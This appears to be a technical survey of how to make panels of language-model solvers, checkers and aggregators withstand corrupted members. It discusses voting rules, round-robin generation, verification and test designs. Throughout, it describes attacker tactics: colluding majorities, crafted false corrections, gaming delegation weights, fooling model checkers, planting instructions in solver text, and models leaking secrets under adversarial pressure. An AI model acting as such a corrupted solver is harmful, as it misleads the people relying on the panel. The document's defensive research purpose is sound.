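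DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for a system in which two thirds of the members must accept an answer and 50 for one in which a majority must. In these systems, a leader proposes an answer and the other members accept it if they think it better than their own. Jo and Park did not run such votes, but assumed that the proposal was the lowest-ranked answer that could still pass. Among nine answers, that is the fourth best under the two-thirds rule and the fifth best under the majority rule. The figure of 50 is therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary majority vote, in which the panel returns its most common answer, would perform.

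The evaluators were also stronger than the models they scored. They included Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, while the scored models were open and had at most 27 billion parameters. A vote among the evaluators might have done as well or better, but Jo and Park did not report that comparison.

Jo and Park tested the geometric median of evaluators' scores on one question, with eight honest evaluators and a growing number of corrupted ones. It chose a correct answer with up to six corrupted evaluators and the attacker's answer with seven, even though the honest evaluators were still the majority. In the published scores, the eight honest evaluators gave the best answer 710 points in total and the attacker's answer 181. Each corrupted evaluator adds 100 points to the attacker's answer and none to the best one, so a simple average would have failed at six. In this example, the geometric median tolerated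 only one more corrupted evaluator than the average.

The attacker's answer was easy to recognise because Jo and Park simulated bad solvers by inserting advertisements and changing numbers. They did not test an attacker who writes a plausible false solution, which honest evaluators could score highly. On the same question, the honest evaluators ranked a wrong answer above two correct ones even though it came from an honest solver.

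### When overruling the vote pays

A builder can use the plain vote by default and override its result only when there is strong evidence against it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, call a change from a wrong answer to a correct one a *rescue* and the reverse a *regression*. With *R* rescues and *D* regressions among *N* questions, accuracy changes by (*R* − *D*)/*N*. They report rescues and regressions separately because the same net gain can come with very different numbers of regressions.

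The experiments used 150 questions from recent mathematics competitions and three open reasoning models. The default answer was the majority vote over 16 responses from one model. Eight further attempts then overruled it if enough of them agreed on a different answer. These attempts were more reasoning by the same model, programs that the model wrote and a computer ran, or reasoning by a different model, called the helper. The table gives the average net change in accuracy, in percentage points.

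| Source of the eight attempts | 5 must agree | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate helper | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Less accurate helper | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model rarely overruled the vote, because the model mostly repeated its earlier answer or failed to agree on another. At every setting, programs corrected wrong votes (rescues) more often than they overturned right ones (regressions). Requiring six programs to agree instead of five removed all the regressions, which had been 0.67 per 100 cases, and lowered the rescues only from 2.81 to 2.59. These figures rest on few questions. When all eight programs had to agree, they overruled the vote on only eight distinct questions.

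A better helper model produced the largest gains, but using the helper alone would have worked as well. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 69.6 per cent by itself and 83.6 per cent when five of eight responses from Qwen3-30B could overrule it. Qwen3-30B scored 84.0 per cent from the same eight responses without the weaker model's vote. No combination clearly improved on the stronger model in the pair.

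Ma and Zhang also measured how often the right answer was among the 16 responses when the vote was wrong. It was there in only 43 per cent of these cases, so no weighting of the responses could have corrected the other 57 per cent.

The experiments included no attackers, and the agreement requirement would not stop an attacker who controls the helper. All eight helper responses come from one model, so a corrupted helper can return the same wrong answer eight times and overrule any vote. A builder concerned about attack could instead require agreement among several unrelated helpers. Programs give no protection if the original model is corrupted, because that model writes them. But overruling the vote can still correct the result in that case if the helper is uncorrupted.

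### Delegated votes

Sakai and colleagues overrule majorities by letting uncertain voters pass on part of their vote. They sampled Qwen3-1.7B 128 times on each question and divided the responses into 16 groups of eight. Each group acts as one voter and backs its most common answer. It keeps a share *α* of its vote for that answer and passes the rest to groups whose written reasoning resembles its own. The more its eight responses agree, the larger *α* is. The receiving groups keep part of what they are given and pass on the rest, until all the weight has settled on answers.

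On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, delegation scored 42.2 per cent and a majority vote over the groups scored 40.7 per cent. The two methods could differ only on the 8,099 questions where no answer had at least 12 of the 16 votes. On those questions, delegation replaced a wrong majority answer with the correct one 366 times and a correct majority answer with a wrong one 185 times.

Sakai and colleagues derive when a minority wins, in a simplified model where all the voters on one side behave alike. Let *k* voters support answer A and *m* support answer B, with *n* voters in all. Let *r* = (1 − *α*)/*α* be the weight a voter gives away for each unit it keeps, and let *λ* be the share of the given weight that goes to the other side. B overturns A if

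$$n\,(r_A\lambda_A-r_B\lambda_B)>k-m.$$

On one philosophy question, ten groups backed a wrong answer and six backed the correct one. The ten reached their answer by unrelated lines of reasoning, so they sent more than half of their delegated weight to the six, whose reasoning was similar. The left side of the formula was 5.4, more than the majority's lead of 4, and the minority won. Across the questions where a comparison was possible, the formula predicted the winner 96.5 per cent of the time.

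The same formula shows how attackers could exploit the rule. Suppose ten honest voters return 408 with *α* = 0.6 and divide the rest of their votes evenly among all the others, while six attackers return 308 and keep their whole votes. The honest voters send six fifteenths of their delegated weight to the attackers and get none back, so the left side is 16 × (0.4/0.6) × 0.4 = 4.27. This exceeds the lead of 4, so the attackers win a vote they would otherwise have lost by ten to six. They could attract more weight by imitating the honest voters' reasoning until the last step.

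Sakai and colleagues did not test this, and all their voters were samples of one honest model. They did see the problem arise by accident, when the samples agreed with one another more on a wrong answer than on the correct one. A large lead gives some safety, because delegation cannot overturn a 12 to 4 majority whose members keep at least two thirds of their votes.

### Letting unsure solvers abstain

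A simpler way to use confidence is to give each solver a weight of one or zero. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proves a version of Condorcet's theorem for solvers that vote only if they have reason to think they are competent. Each solver first answers a series of practice questions and learns privately whether each answer was right. From this record, it calculates the probability that its accuracy is above one half, and votes on the final question only if this probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

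In Karge's simulations, half of the solvers were right with probability 0.75 and the other half with probability 0.35, and each had 19 practice questions. A solver with no prior opinion about its accuracy and a threshold of one half votes if it got at least ten right. About 99 per cent of the strong solvers and about 9 per cent of the weak ones vote. The average accuracy of those who vote is 0.72, compared with 0.55 for the whole panel. For 50 solvers, the chance of a correct majority is about 99 per cent with abstention and 73 per cent without it, using a normal approximation.

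The guaranteed accuracy is much lower. If solver *i* votes with probability *q*ᵢ and *T* counts the practice questions and the final one, Karge proves that the majority is right with probability at least

$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\left(\sum_i(2p_i-1)\,q_i\right)^2}{2\sum_i\left((T-1)(2p_i-1)^2+4\right)}\right).$$

For the 50 solvers above, the bound is only about 17 per cent, but it approaches certainty as the panel grows, provided that average accuracy stays above one half and competent solvers keep a minimum chance of voting. Very strict thresholds lowered accuracy in the simulations because even good solvers stopped voting.

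Karge tested no language models and assumes that solvers err independently and follow the abstention rule honestly. An attacker would ignore the rule and always vote. If the builder keeps the records and decides who votes, the attacker has to do well in practice before it can vote, but a competent attacker can do that.

Abstention also leaves fewer honest votes to outweigh an attacker's. Suppose four honest solvers with an accuracy of 0.8 and three with an accuracy of 0.6 vote on a question with two answers, and a coin toss settles ties. Without attackers, the panel is right about 90 per cent of the time whether or not the three weaker solvers vote. With two attackers who always vote wrong, it is right 68 per cent of the time if all seven honest solvers vote and 61 per cent if the weaker three abstain.

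## What to do when most solvers may be corrupted

Suppose three of five solvers are corrupted and return 308, while the two honest ones return the correct answer, 408. Because of the majority barrier, no rule that treats all solvers alike and all answers alike can select 408 here and still protect the panel against a corrupted minority. Credibility scores can give the honest solvers more weight, but only after a judge has recognised several wrong results. The builder therefore needs information beyond the five answers, which can come from the solvers' reasoning or from checking the answers.

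Few of these methods have been tested against an attacker. *The Consensus Trap* tested its method against corrupted majorities, but the experiments below on pairing solvers with checkers, comparing lines of reasoning and training an aggregator involved only honest mistakes.

### Taking turns at one answer

In the *round-robin generation* of *The Consensus Trap*, solvers write an answer together instead of voting on finished ones:

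1. The first solver starts an answer and stops after a fixed number of tokens, 100 in the main experiments.
2. The next solver reads the question and everything written so far, and continues from exactly that point.
3. The solvers keep taking turns in a fixed order until one of them ends the answer or the text reaches a length limit.
4. The panel writes several answers in this way, usually as many as it has solvers.
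5. A program takes a majority vote over the results.

For example, a corrupted solver working out 17 × 24 writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 308. An honest solver takes the next turn and points out that 340 + 68 is 408. The third solver is also corrupted, but it has to continue a text that now contains the correct sum. If it builds on that sum, the honest solver has changed the result without a majority, and nobody needed to know in advance which solvers were honest.

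### The condition for progress

Let *V* measure how strongly the text so far favours the attacker's answer over the correct one. Let *R* be the smallest average fall in *V* that an honest turn produces from any text it may have to continue, and let *D* be the largest average rise that a corrupted turn produces. After one full round with two honest and three corrupted solvers, the expected change in *V* is at most −2*R* + 3*D*. The text is therefore sure to improve on average if

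$$2R > 3D.$$

In general, the corrupted share of the panel must be below *R*/(*R* + *D*), where *R* is how much an honest solver's turn corrects and *D* is how much a corrupted solver's turn spoils. If *R* is twice *D*, the limit is two thirds, so a panel of five can withstand three corrupted solvers but not four.

*R* and *D* are worst cases that nobody has measured. *The Consensus Trap* instead measured averages on 32 algebra questions, using five copies of Llama-3.3-70B, three of them corrupted. After each turn, an uncorrupted copy of the model read the text, and the experimenters recorded its log-odds for the correct answer against the attacker's. In complete rounds, an honest turn raised the log-odds by 0.352 on average and a corrupted turn lowered them by 0.047. The net gain per round was 2 × 0.352 − 3 × 0.047, or about 0.56, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about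 1.8. Only 57 per cent of rounds improved the text.

On these averages, each corrupted turn could have done five times as much harm before cancelling the benefit of the honest turns. This is a wide safety margin, but it also suggests that the corrupted solvers were mild attackers, which often continued a correct line of reasoning despite their instructions.

### Results against corrupted majorities

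The main experiments used two Llama models (Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout), two Qwen models (Qwen3-30B and Qwen2.5-Coder) and one Mistral model, on six benchmarks of mathematics, logical ordering and object tracking. Each panel had five copies of one model. The corrupted copies received an extra private instruction that favoured the same wrong answer. This instruction was a confident suggestion in the main setting and a command in a harsher one.

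With the suggestion, round-robin generation beat a majority vote by 25.1 percentage points on average when three or four solvers were corrupted, and by 0.1 points when one or two were. The largest gain came from Llama-3.3-70B on a benchmark that asks where seven objects end up after a series of swaps. With three corrupted solvers, the vote was right on 0.8 per cent of questions and round-robin generation on 89.1 per cent. With four, the figures were 0 and 65.6 per cent.

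The average of 0.1 points combines large gains and large losses. With two corrupted solvers, Qwen3-30B rose from 67.1 to 95.3 per cent on one of the ordering benchmarks, but Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 81.2 to 64.1 per cent on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and from 87.5 to 74.2 per cent on MATH500. Two corrupted solvers write part of every answer in round-robin generation, whereas in an ordinary vote they control only their own two votes.

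The command made these losses much worse. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a majority vote. The averages for the command are calculated from the published results for each model and benchmark.

| Corrupted solvers among five | Suggestion | Command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| 2 | +0.2 | −10.8 |
| 3 | +28.0 | +29.3 |
| 4 | +22.2 | +8.7 |

A builder who expects forceful attacks therefore has to judge how likely a corrupted majority is. If the number of corrupted solvers is either two or three, round-robin generation is better on average only when the chance of three is above about 27 per cent. *The Consensus Trap* recommends ordinary voting as the default and round-robin generation where a corrupted majority is plausible.

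The final vote helps only if most of the shared answers are right. Under the command with three corrupted solvers, Llama-4-Scout was right on 59.3 per cent of questions with one shared answer and 72.8 per cent with a vote over forty. With four corrupted solvers, a single shared answer was right about 40 per cent of the time, and voting over forty lowered accuracy by 6.8 points. Condorcet's theorem predicts such a drop when voters are usually wrong.

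### Panels of strong and weak solvers

Other experiments used the command as the attack and tested mixes of large (70-billion-parameter) and small (8-billion-parameter) Llama models on 72 questions from two benchmarks. With three corrupted large solvers and two honest small ones, accuracy rose from 18.1 per cent under a vote to 86.1 per cent. With three corrupted small solvers and two honest ones, one large and one small, it fell from 75.0 to 72.2 per cent. It fell further, from 98.6 to 83.3 per cent, with two corrupted small solvers and three honest large ones.

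The method helped most when the corrupted solvers were the more capable ones. This is probably because a strong model follows a correct step once it reads one, even when instructed to favour another answer. If so, the result is less reassuring when an attacker has changed the model itself, because that model may not respond to good reasoning at all.

### Comparison with debate

*The Consensus Trap* also ran a two-round debate, in which the corrupted solvers kept their instructions in both rounds. Round-robin generation beat this debate by 21.1 points under majority corruption and 5.3 points under minority corruption, although the debate could use twice as many output tokens.

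Under majority corruption, debate was 14.8 points more accurate when the solvers wrote their second-round answers in turns. But over all settings, this combination scored 71.2 per cent, compared with 77.2 for round-robin generation alone. The honest solvers' corrections were probably weaker because they had read three finished arguments for the wrong answer before starting.

Accuracy also depends on the length of a turn. In panels of three with two corrupted solvers, accuracy was 9.6 per cent with turns of 10 tokens, which are too short to complete a step of reasoning. It rose to 33.8 per cent at 150 and 300 tokens, then fell to 32.3 per cent at 500, when corrupted solvers could write for longer without interruption.

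Round-robin generation, in which solvers take turns, adds little time if the software reuses its earlier work on the shared text. On one set of servers, it took about 10 per cent longer than a vote, despite needing roughly five times as many requests.

### Attackers that adapt

All these results come from attackers with a fixed instruction. A corrupted solver could read the growing answer, but its instruction did not cover how to respond to corrections or exploit the turn-taking. *The Consensus Trap* leaves adaptive attacks to future work.

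An attacker that takes the first turn could write "308" and end the answer before any honest solver has contributed. If each of the five solvers starts one of the five answers, three attackers can do this three times and win the final vote three to two. The builder can prevent this by refusing to let an answer end until every solver has had a turn. Attackers could still present false corrections as honest ones, or bury a correct step under a long, plausible objection without deleting it. Honest solvers would then have to recognise which correction is right, as they do in a debate.

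### Checking the answer instead

For some verifiable tasks, a program can check an answer without trusting anyone's reasoning, for example by dividing 408 by 24. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong answer and *complete* if it never rejects a correct one.

If a checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, the panel needs only one correct answer, however many solvers disagree with it. If two honest solvers are each right with probability 0.8, independently of each other, at least one of them returns the correct answer with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The panel is therefore right 96 per cent of the time whether it has three attackers or three hundred, provided that every answer is checked. A majority vote would fail in both cases because the attackers outnumber the honest solvers.

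Some harder tasks also have exact checks. A program can quickly check a completed Sudoku grid, although finding the solution may take a long search. A proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, can check mathematical answers, provided that the formal statement matches the original question.

Some checks use random choices to save work. Suppose a solver claims that the product of two large matrices *A* and *B* is *C*. In Freivalds' test, the checker picks a random vector *x* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*, which takes far less calculation than multiplying the matrices. A correct product always passes, while a wrong one passes with probability at most one half, so the chance that a wrong product passes ten tests with independently chosen vectors is less than one in a thousand. The checker must choose *x* after receiving the answer, because an attacker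 who knew *x* could design a wrong product that passes.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study repeated checks by a person who may also make mistakes. They prove an upper bound on the chance of accepting a false claim. The bound holds whatever strategy the language model uses, as long as there is a known limit on the chance that each check passes a false claim. Adding checks makes accepting a false claim less likely, but it also increases the chance of rejecting a true one by mistake.

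Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time, and a true one passes 98 per cent of the time. If the claim must pass five checks, the false one gets through with probability 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03 and the true one with probability 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90. With ten checks, the probabilities fall to 0.001 and 0.82. The best number of checks therefore depends on how harmful a missing answer is.

### A checker that makes mistakes

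Many tasks have no exact check, so the builder may have to use a language model to check answers. The model's *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of correct answers it rejects.

Suppose three attackers return 308, and each of the two honest solvers returns 408 with probability 0.8 and 308 otherwise. The checker examines each distinct answer once, and the panel returns an answer only if the checker accepts that answer and no other. Assume the checker rejects a correct answer 10 per cent of the time and its mistakes on the two answers are independent.

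If the checker also accepts a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, the panel is right when at least one honest solver returns 408 and the checker accepts 408 and rejects 308. The probability of this is 0.96 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.778. The panel is wrong when the checker accepts 308 and either rejects 408 or never receives it, which has a probability of 0.1 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.9) = 0.014. In the remaining cases, the panel returns no result.

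| False acceptance rate | Right | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.4% | 0% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 77.8% | 1.4% | 20.9% |
| 50% | 43.2% | 6.8% | 50.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 13.6% | 86.4% |

A majority vote would always be wrong, so even a poor checker is a large improvement. But if the builder used a vote to choose among several accepted answers, the attackers would win every time.

A checker also changes the attackers' best tactic. They do most harm in a plain vote by agreeing, but with a checker they do more harm by returning three different wrong answers, because each one is another chance to mislead it. If every wrong answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of acceptance, and honest errors match one of the attackers' answers, this change of tactic lowers the panel's accuracy from 77.8 to 63.0 per cent and raises the share of wrong results from 1.4 to 3.3 per cent. For the same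 reason, the builder should allow each solver only one answer.

The bottom rows of the table are the ones to plan for if attackers can study the checker. Builders usually measure false acceptance on honest mistakes, but an attacker may find a wrong answer that the checker accepts far more often. Because good average performance can hide an exploitable weakness, Zhang and colleagues allow a model as a checker in their method only if its chance of accepting a false claim stays below some limit for every strategy an attacker could use. In their simulations, a language model rejected most of the wrong answers that another model had been instructed to defend, which is encouraging but does not establish such a limit.

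### Which checkers suit which solvers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks. The models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. A checker read the question and a proposed answer, reasoned about the answer, and judged it correct or incorrect.

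They measure a checker's usefulness by its *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a share *s* of the answers is correct, the false acceptance rate is *a*, and the false rejection rate is *b*, this is

$$\frac{s(1-b)}{s(1-b)+(1-s)a}-s.$$

In the panel with three attackers, 32 per cent of individual answers are correct on average. With *a* and *b* both at 0.1, 81 per cent of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 49 points. If *a* rises to 0.5, the gain falls to 14 points. If *a* rises to 0.9, the gain is zero, because the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

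The formula assumes that a solver can keep trying until the checker accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues tested it on 144 solver-checker pairs, with at most ten attempts per question, and found that it predicted the actual improvement well. A builder can therefore compare checkers by running each one once over a set of answers.

Models were least useful when checking their own answers, somewhat more useful when checking a model from the same family, and most useful when checking one from a different family. Checkers accepted wrong answers more often the more closely their own written solutions resembled the solver's. Stronger models were better at checking other families' work, but not at improving their own answers.

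One reason may be that strong reasoning models already check their work as they write, so a second check by the same model finds little more. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 per cent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Checking helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than with factual questions, where the checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver. It also helped less with matrix multiplication. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shortcut for checking a product. That may be true for a language model that works through the multiplication again, but a program can use Freivalds' test as a shortcut.

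The solvers studied were all trying to answer correctly. The result about families still matters for defence, because a checker from the solvers' own family may share their honest mistakes and any corruption inherited from their common base model.

### Comparing reasoning where solvers diverge

A checker that reads one response at a time may overlook the exact step that separates two answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, propose AgentAuditor, which compares the responses at that step:

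1. A program splits each solver's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps with similar meanings, so that the responses form a tree with shared beginnings and separate branches.
3. At each fork, a language model called the auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps on every branch.
4. The auditor picks the branch with the best support, judging its facts, logic and assumptions, and moves on to the next fork.

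Suppose all five solvers write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, but three then give the total as 308 and two give it as 408. The auditor only has to work out 340 + 68, and the number of solvers who gave each total is not evidence of which is correct.

Language models still tend to favour the popular branch, so Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on pairs of correct and incorrect branches. They varied which branch had more support, so that the auditor could not learn to rely on the count.

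Replacing the final majority vote with AgentAuditor raised accuracy by about 3.2 points on average across four ways of organising a panel and four benchmarks. The next table separates questions the majority answered correctly from those that only a minority did. The ordinary judge is a language model that reads the full responses. AMC is a set of questions from American mathematics competitions.

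| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary judge | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

On GSM8K, AgentAuditor overturned 2.7 per cent of correct majorities and recovered the right answer in 65.4 per cent of the cases where only a minority had it. It therefore improves overall accuracy if there is at least one such minority case for every 24 correct majorities. On AMC, the required ratio is about one to ten. AgentAuditor also used about 45 per cent fewer tokens than the ordinary judge, because it read only the parts of the responses near each fork.

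The solvers had at most 8 billion parameters, and the benefit shrank as they improved. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, it was between 0.4 and 0.7 points. The method also needs at least one solver to produce a correct line of reasoning, so it cannot help if every solver makes the same mistake.

The wrong majorities in these experiments arose from honest errors. An attacker could make its false step look well supported, or make the tree misleading by copying the honest solvers' reasoning until late in the answer. Yang and colleagues also let the system keep several branches and, if it cannot decide between their answers, return the one with the most support. A builder who fears a corrupted majority should change this rule so that the system returns no answer when it cannot decide.

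### Training a model to combine answers

The aggregator in *The Majority is not always right* reads eight solutions and writes its own, which need not match any solver's answer. It can combine correct steps from several failed attempts, so it can sometimes be right when every solver was wrong.

To train it, the researchers collected groups of eight solutions from Qwen3-1.7B to about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. They then trained another copy of that model with a reward of one for a correct final answer and zero otherwise. The training data included all the groups with a wrong majority, plus half as many with a correct one.

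The mix of training data affected the aggregator's accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, it scored 64.2 per cent when trained only on groups with wrong majorities, which gave it no examples of when to trust a majority. It scored 66.2 per cent when the data included every group with a right majority, and 70.7 per cent with the chosen mixture.

The table compares methods on four sets of 30 contest problems. The first three result columns use solutions from Qwen3-1.7B, and the last two use solutions from the stronger Qwen3-8B.

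| Contest | Vote, 1.7B | Untrained aggregator, 1.7B | Trained aggregator, 1.7B | Vote, 8B | Trained aggregator, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.9% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 81.6% | 82.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 45.9% | 44.9% | 50.0% | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| HMMT 2024 | 29.0% | 29.5% | 33.3% | 44.6% | 53.0% |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.7% | 27.9% | 32.1% | 56.4% | 60.7% |

The trained aggregator beat the vote in all eight comparisons, even when the solutions came from a much stronger model. Without training, the same model did little better than the vote on two contests and worse on the other two. The trained aggregator's advantage was largest when the leading answer had few votes, and it did about as well as the vote when most of the eight solutions agreed.

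That pattern helps less against attackers, because colluding solvers produce the large, united majorities on which the aggregator gained least. The mistakes in its training examples also all came from one honest model. A builder could add to the training data groups of solutions in which most solvers follow an attacker's instruction, since the reward requires only a known answer, but *The Majority is not always right* did not test this.

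Both the auditor and the aggregator read text that attackers write, which may contain instructions as well as false reasoning. If either model follows the instructions, the attacker decides the result without a majority. When an exact check exists, the builder can run it on the model's answer and return the answer only if it passes. An attacker who misleads the model can then prevent a result but can't cause a wrong one.

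## Measuring what the protection costs in accuracy

A panel that withstands a corrupted member can still be the wrong choice, because its best member alone may be more accurate when nobody attacks. On the Colombian law questions, the vote scored about six points below the best model. Whether the protection justifies this loss of accuracy depends on how likely an attack is and what kind the builder expects.

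### One strong solver against a panel of five

Suppose a builder can use either one solver that is right with probability 0.95 or a panel of five independent solvers that are each right with probability 0.80. Each question has two possible answers, and a corrupted solver always gives the wrong one.

If an attacker corrupts each solver independently with probability *q*, the single solver is right with probability 0.95(1 − *q*). Each panel member is right with probability 0.80(1 − *q*), which replaces *p* in Condorcet's formula.

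| Chance that a solver is corrupted | Single solver | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.942 |
| 0.05 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| 0.10 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| 0.20 | 0.760 | 0.749 |

The panel is more accurate only when *q* lies between about 0.03 and 0.16, and its advantage is always less than one percentage point. Below that range, attacks are too rare for the panel's protection to make up for its lower clean accuracy. Above it, the panel too often has two or more corrupted members. The chance of this is 8 per cent at *q* = 0.10 and 26 per cent at *q* = 0.20.

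However, if the attacker can corrupt exactly one solver and picks one that the builder is using, the single solver's accuracy falls to 0, while the panel's falls only to 0.819.

If each solver is corrupted independently with probability *q*, the expected share of corrupted solvers is *q* for both a panel of five and a single solver, although the panel gives the attacker five chances instead of one. This is a reasonable model of scattered accidents, such as infected computers. A targeted attack is a better model of somebody who wants a particular wrong result. An attacker who can corrupt only one solver leaves four honest ones on the panel, but none if the system uses a single solver.

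A small risk of targeted attack is enough to justify the panel. If such an attack affects a share *t* of questions, the single solver scores 0.950 − 0.950*t* and the panel scores 0.942 − 0.123*t*, so the panel is more accurate once *t* exceeds about 1 per cent.

### Adding weaker solvers to a strong one

The builder can also put the strong solver on the panel. If it votes with four solvers of accuracy 0.80, they overrule it whenever at least three of them oppose it. They correct a mistake with probability 0.05 × 0.819 = 0.041 and overrule a correct answer with probability 0.95 × 0.027 = 0.026. The panel's accuracy is therefore 0.965, higher than the strong solver's own 0.95. If the attacker corrupts the strong solver, accuracy falls to 0.819, the same as an attacked panel of five ordinary solvers.

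With four companions at 0.70, the corrections fall to 0.033 and the spoiled answers rise to 0.080, so the panel scores 0.903. Two companions at 0.80 also lower accuracy, to 0.944. A solver at 0.95 is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, so companions help only if enough of them to outvote it are right together at least 19 times as often as they are wrong together. Four independent companions at 0.80 meet this condition with a ratio of 30. Shared mistakes lower the ratio because they make the companions wrong together more often.

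Results with real models are mixed. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested current models on 3,076 medical examination questions. A vote among twelve of them scored 88.0 per cent, against 88.3 for the best single model, and cost 10.2 times as much. The best committee of four scored 89.4 per cent at 3.1 times the cost, but Nananukul and Kejriwal picked it after seeing the results. Twelve models allow 495 committees of four, so part of the best committee's lead is probably luck.

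Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, had nine models from six developers vote on six benchmarks. The vote averaged 86.38 per cent, compared with 83.92 for the best single model and 84.91 for ten samples of one model. On MMLU, however, the vote scored 90.09 per cent, the best model 90.11 and the repeated samples 90.63. Using this panel instead of repeated sampling would therefore lower accuracy by about half a point on MMLU, but would not lower the average across the six benchmarks.

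### A test in six steps

1. **Fix the threat model.** Write down the largest number of bad participants, *f*, that the panel should withstand, what they can see, and how the program counts votes. Collect questions with known answers, and set some aside for the final measurement.

2. **Choose the baselines.** Use the best single solver, and repeated samples of that solver that together cost as many tokens as the panel. Pick the solver on separate questions, so that luck in the final test doesn't decide which one counts as best.

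3. **Measure clean accuracy.** Run the panel and both baselines on the same questions without any bad participants.

4. **Add bad participants.** Replace one honest solver, then two, and so on up to *f*, so that the panel stays the same size. Test noisy, confidently wrong, strategic and sycophantic participants separately. The strategic one should vote for the mistake that honest solvers make most often, and the sycophantic one needs a wrong hint from a user or a look at the other solvers' answers before it votes.

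5. **Compare the clean and attacked runs question by question.** *MADBench* pairs its runs in this way. Report both accuracies with their intervals, and count the results that the attack spoiled and those that it happened to correct.

6. **Let the attacker adapt.** Tell it the voting rule, the threshold and the tie-break order, and let it try different tactics on the practice questions. Then measure its best tactic on the questions set aside in the first step.

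Suppose a panel gets 282 of 300 questions right without an attack and 246 with one. The 95 per cent intervals are roughly 91 to 96 per cent for clean accuracy and 77 to 86 per cent for attacked accuracy. If the attack made 42 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right, the loss is 12 points, with an interval of about 8 to 16. A test with 30 questions gives a much less precise estimate. Lee and colleagues' 93 per cent on HMMT corresponds to 28 of 30 problems, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 79 to 98 per cent.

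The last step matters because an average can hide the weakness an attacker would exploit. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested single defending models against attacking models in a range of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall failure rate, though not significantly lower than GPT-5.4's, but in one scenario it gave away a secret in 30 of 60 trials, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the attacker invented an authority, Gemini failed in 26 of 60 trials, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none. A builder should therefore report both the average and the worst result for each number of attackers.

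These differences also suggest that a vote among the three models could resist the invented authority, since two of them almost never yielded to it. The vote could not protect the secret, because the secret is exposed if even one model reveals it.

### Baselines that cost the same

A panel of five solvers makes five calls where a single solver makes one, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of systems whose members communicate. Such a system beat a single run of one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the single model could also answer repeatedly and vote.

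*Debate or Vote* shows how the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the paper's single runs averaged 67.0 per cent over 14 pairs of model and benchmark, and debate among five solvers averaged 71.5 per cent. A vote over five separate answers averaged 74.7 per cent and used fewer resources than debate, so debate looks useful only when compared with single runs.

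*PACE* distinguishes six resources: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools. A builder should decide which of these to match before looking at the results. A gain counts only if the baseline used at least as much of every matched resource. A baseline that used no more of any matched resource and scored at least as well rules out the gain. Otherwise, the comparison is inconclusive.

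For a debate among *K* solvers over *T* rounds, the number of single samples that use the same number of tokens is

$$k = KT+(T-1)K(K-1)r,$$

where *r* is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The formula assumes that each solver reads only the others' messages from the previous round. With five solvers, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, it gives 20, so the fair comparison is with 20 samples.

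Defences that use several rounds can need even more calls. The method of Lee and colleagues, in which solvers score one another's answers, needs *n*(1 + 2*T*) calls for *n* solvers and *T* rounds. Seven solvers over six rounds make 91 calls, compared with seven for a plain vote. On HMMT, a plain vote over the first answers would have been right every time, so the other 84 calls lowered the panel's accuracy by seven points.

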